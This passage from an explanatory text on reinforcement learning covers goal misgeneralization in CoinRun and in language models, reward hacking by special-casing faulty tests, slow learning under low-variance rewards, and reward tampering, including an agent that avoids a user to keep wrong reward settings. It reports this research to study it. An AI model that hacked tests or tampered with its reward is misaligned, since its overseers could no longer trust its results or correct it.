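These experiments also don't show how the methods would work in a deployed assistant, which has to handle both questions with one right answer and requests with thousands of good ones. Inverse probability scaling with a correct-or-incorrect reward handles both, since a single correct answer gets all the target probability. A percentile threshold can fail on questions with one right answer, because it can raise a wrong answer to the same target probability as the right one when both score near the top of the batch.

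## When a correct reward teaches the wrong goal

Changing the objective helps only if training then finds the policy that the objective favours. Sometimes training finds another policy that earns as much reward during training but behaves differently afterwards. The best-known example comes from the video game CoinRun.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places, it still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

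This is goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but earns little reward, because it acts as if it were maximising a different reward. In training, running right and fetching the coin had earned exactly the same reward, so the agent never scored lower for running right.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude policy that only moves right, with occasional jumps, got it in 55.50% because the coin often lies in its path. The trained agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues raised the success rate to 71.70% with a proprietary method that inferred two candidate goals from unscored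 images of the new levels and let a person choose between them.

An agent can learn a stranger goal than "go to where the coin was". Langosco and colleagues' agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that predicted future reward, and the two learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic predicted the most reward next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there.

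### Why a correct specification is not enough

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) gives the general argument. Training selects a network by its score on the training data. If two networks both score well there but behave differently elsewhere, the scores don't determine which one training produces. That depends on which behaviour is easier for the network to learn and on chance factors such as its random starting parameters. A more accurate reward doesn't help, because the reward was already correct for everything the agent did in training.

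Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe them. Another of their examples involved no reinforcement learning. They showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown values, in which the model asked for each value before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?"

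An agent may still learn the wrong goal even if training includes a few situations that distinguish it from the right one. Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1 and is at the right end of 99 out of 100 training levels, but in a random place in the other. If an agent that always runs right still gets the coin in 55% of the levels with random placement, its average reward is 0.9955, which is 0.0045 below the maximum. Training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum could therefore stop at this policy. When the coin is randomly placed in every level, the same policy averages 0.55.

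Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose rewards are scaled from 0 to 1 and training accepts any policy whose reward falls short of the best possible by no more than a set amount. If the share of training situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one is no larger than that amount, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal. The theorem does not show that training will produce such a policy. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. But in Langosco and colleagues' maze experiment, where the cheese was always in or near one corner during training, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the training mazes allowed the cheese to be quite far from it.

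Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that chooses the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If an agent always runs right, the adversary will pick levels where it misses the coin, so doing well on average isn't enough. They prove that a policy close to the best under this worst-case objective is also close to the best in any mixture of the situations covered. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind misgeneralized less than standard training but didn't eliminate the problem. The approach also requires a way to generate situations that reveal the wrong goal, and a reward that is still correct in them.

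CoinRun is a failure of learning under the thought experiment from the first section. The reward was already exact, so correcting it would change nothing. Perfect optimisation in every situation the agent will meet would remove the fault, because the agent earns more by fetching a moved coin than by running past it. A worst-case objective can help only because real optimisation is imperfect. If optimisation were perfect, average reward would be enough as long as every kind of level had some chance of appearing in training.

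Both this failure and mode collapse can begin when different behaviors earn the same reward. In CoinRun, the policies are equally good only in training. Once the coin moves, the failure shows up in the original reward, and training on more varied levels can correct it. In mode collapse, the answers are equally good wherever the model gives them, so a model that repeats one excellent story would earn no more reward by varying it, even if it were trained on more prompts.

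### Tests on language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built an analogue of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and trained ten models with GRPO on 1,266 of them, with option A always the correct answer. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

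Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the share of questions on which it chose A rose from 26% to 94%. Always choosing A would give an accuracy of about 25%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward, although the same shortcut was available to them.

Some models still reached the right number in their written reasoning but then chose the wrong option, usually A. The table shows how often this happened, as judged by another language model.

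| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with A always correct | Then retrained on shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

The exact shares are uncertain, because a simpler check that compared the last number in the reasoning with the solution found 19% for Qwen2.5-3B where the judge found 66%. The share rose sharply by both measures. The reward depended only on the chosen letter and the format, so nothing in training required the letter to follow from the reasoning.

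The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% when trained on shuffled options instead. On one prompt that offered a harmful option and an honest one, it chose the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. Retraining the model on shuffled options did not reliably remove the habit, and two of the three retrained versions still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions.

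That persistence fits a larger experiment with simpler agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to find a second object. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. The agents' preferences were consistent enough that, in about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object for each agent predicted which object that agent would choose more often.

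Agents kept the goals they learned in the first stage of training even when the second stage gave no reward for them, so a correct reward in the last stage doesn't erase what earlier stages taught. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being a cross, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing.

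It is harder to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. An agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour instead. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

### Hacking learned from honest answers

In all these cases, the training situations left it unclear which goal was intended. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) produced bad behaviour without that ambiguity. They trained a model on only good answers, then tested it on the same kind of task.

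The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write short programs. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one wrong test expected the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A program can pass such a test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. They first instructed the model to pass the tests even if that took a hack, and 28% of its answers were hacks. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones with the help of a language model as judge, and checked the selection by hand, which left 146 honest answers.

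They then trained the model on these answers in two ways. When they kept the instruction to pass the tests in the prompts, hacking fell, as one would expect. When they removed the instruction, the model hacked significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind. The increase was nearly as large as from training only on hacks with the instruction kept in. (A reader objected that this last comparison is unfair, since training with the instruction teaches a model to hack when told to, not by default.)

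The most likely explanation is that the model learned from the reasoning before each answer. In half of the 146 reasoning traces, the model mentioned the test cases. In 32% it said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In one trace, it considered adding a condition to get around the wrong expectations, then decided to write the correct logic. Because the instruction had been removed from the prompt, training taught the model to think this way without being told to.

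Training on answers with honest endings can still increase hacking if it makes a model consider hacking more often. Suppose a model considers hacking in 10% of its answers and goes through with it in half of those, so it hacks in 5% of its answers. If training makes it consider hacking in 40% of its answers and go through with it in a quarter of those, its hacking rate doubles to 10%. A model that already considers hacking in 90% of its answers, and also goes through with it half the time, starts at 45%, so the same habits after training would lower its rate to 10%. The results for other models fit this pattern. Training on the same 146 answers increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In every model, hacking was more common after this training than after training with the instruction kept in.

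Some of the effect may come from *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait. Researchers first observed this between copies of the same base model, so Azarbal and colleagues took the effect on other models as evidence of another cause. That inference is weaker now, because *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites later work in which a trait passed between model families and persisted after the whole dataset was paraphrased. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would help separate the explanations. Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable, but the study didn't include it.

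Turner sees the result as support for his older claim that reward strengthens whatever computation led to a rewarded answer. One commenter replied that this conflates two claims. Training on a line of reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more likely, but it changes the network in whatever way most easily produces the same words, and that doesn't necessarily strengthen the internal process that originally produced them.

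The labels were right about the programs, but a designer who also read the reasoning might have given some of it a lower score, so whether the labels were perfect depends on what they cover. If we accept them as exact, this too is a failure of learning, because a model that fitted the training data perfectly would never hack on such problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have let the model try hacks under the new prompt and scored them 0, but here the researchers removed the hacks, so training never penalised one. They say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack.

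The effect also works in the other direction. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes generating answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then training on those answers as if the prompts had permitted misbehaviour. This reduced gaming of flawed rewards without correcting them.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A model can also learn the right answer too slowly even when the reward favours it. Suppose a model gives a good answer A and a mediocre answer B nearly half the time each, and a terrible answer C almost never. Two reward models rank the answers correctly and use the full scale from 0 to 1.

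| | A | B | C | Reward variance | Training time until A reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-spread rewards | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0625 | 13 |
| Bunched rewards | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.0001 | 332 |

*Reward variance* is the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the model's average reward, weighted by how often the model gives each answer. C adds little to the variance because the model rarely gives it. The learning times follow from the gradient equations for a bandit, in which the push towards A is proportional to the difference in reward between A and B, so shrinking that difference from 0.5 to 0.02 makes learning 25 times slower.

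Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance slows learning for language models in general. The minimum time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so it becomes ten times as long when variance falls a thousandfold. They also prove that a reward model that ranks answers perfectly can make learning arbitrarily slow, while one that gets almost every comparison wrong can make it fast if it scores a good answer much higher than the rest. Since variance depends on which answers a language model tends to give, the best reward model for one language model may train another slowly.

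The experiment was run on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. An existing reward model served as the "ground truth" in place of human judgement, and all rewards were put on the same scale. The table shows four of the seven rewards compared.

| Reward | Reward variance | Correct rankings of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on Pythia's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Reward model trained on answers from an existing dataset | 0.314 | 59% |
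| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth with the scores bunched together | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the bunched version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on the ground truth. The advantage didn't last, because gains from the imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse as the model began to exploit their errors.

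"Accurate" here means only that the ranking is right, but a perfectly specified reward must also get the size of the differences right. If A is 0.5 better than B, the bunched scores are wrong even though their order is correct. If A is only 0.02 better, learning the difference slowly does little harm. The comparison with the unaltered ground truth is therefore more relevant here, because its scores were exact by the experiment's own standard.

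Without a KL penalty, perfect optimisation leads to A under either set of rewards in the example, so the delay is a failure of learning. It happens even with exact gradients, unlike settling on a worse arm because of noise. With a penalty at β = 0.1, the bunched rewards also change the best policy, which gives A 99% of the time under the well-spread rewards but only 55% under the bunched ones. Further training would not close that gap. Both effects are close to the reverse of mode collapse, because the model stays too near its original mix of answers.

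### Tampering with the reward

So far, the agent could affect its score only by performing better or worse. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers agents that can also interfere with how the score is produced. It distinguishes the *intended* reward, which encourages the task the designers want, from the *observed* reward, the number that reaches the agent. *Reward tampering* is inappropriate influence on the process that produces this number, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. This differs from exploiting a flaw in an unchanged reward function.

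Let R(s; θ) be the reward for a state of the world s under a reward function with settings θ. An agent that maximises the signal it receives chooses actions to increase

$$\sum_t R(s_t;\theta_t)$$

where θₜ stands for the settings in force at time t, which the agent may be able to change. Another kind of agent judges all future states by the settings in force when it makes its choice, at time k:

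$$\sum_t R(s_t;\theta_k)$$

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. But the grid has squares that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them. Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks, and both rewards start out correct. An agent that delivers only the diamond receives 1 per step. If it first switches the reward for rocks to +1 and then delivers everything, it receives 3 per step, but the intended reward is −1.

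The signal-maximising agent therefore tampers. The other agent has no reason to, since by the original settings the plan is worth −1. (In the original version of the example, the settings start out wrong and a visit to the user corrects them. Depending on how it plans ahead, the second kind of agent may then avoid the user to protect the wrong settings.)

Better optimisation makes tampering more likely, whereas it would fix the misgeneralisation in CoinRun. The result of the thought experiment depends on what counts as an exact reward. If only the initial settings must be exact, tampering persists through both steps, and the fault lies in an objective that adds up whatever the agent receives. If every number the agent receives must match the intended reward, tampering is impossible by assumption, and the fault lies in the reward process. Either way, the cause differs from that of mode collapse.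 A single tampered outcome is bad by the intended reward, while each of a collapsed model's answers is good. The agent that doesn't tamper also maximises a plain sum of rewards.

These formulas describe what an ideal agent would do, but a trained model may not be pursuing its reward at all. Turner argues that reward shapes a model's behaviour without necessarily becoming the model's goal. But a model that did learn to pursue reward could look just like one that had learned the task, as long as it had no chance to tamper. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore notes that tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Experiments are needed to find out which goal a given model has learned. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the CoinRun agent as a famous case of right outputs for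 wrong reasons, and propose a way to measure how much a language model seeks reward.
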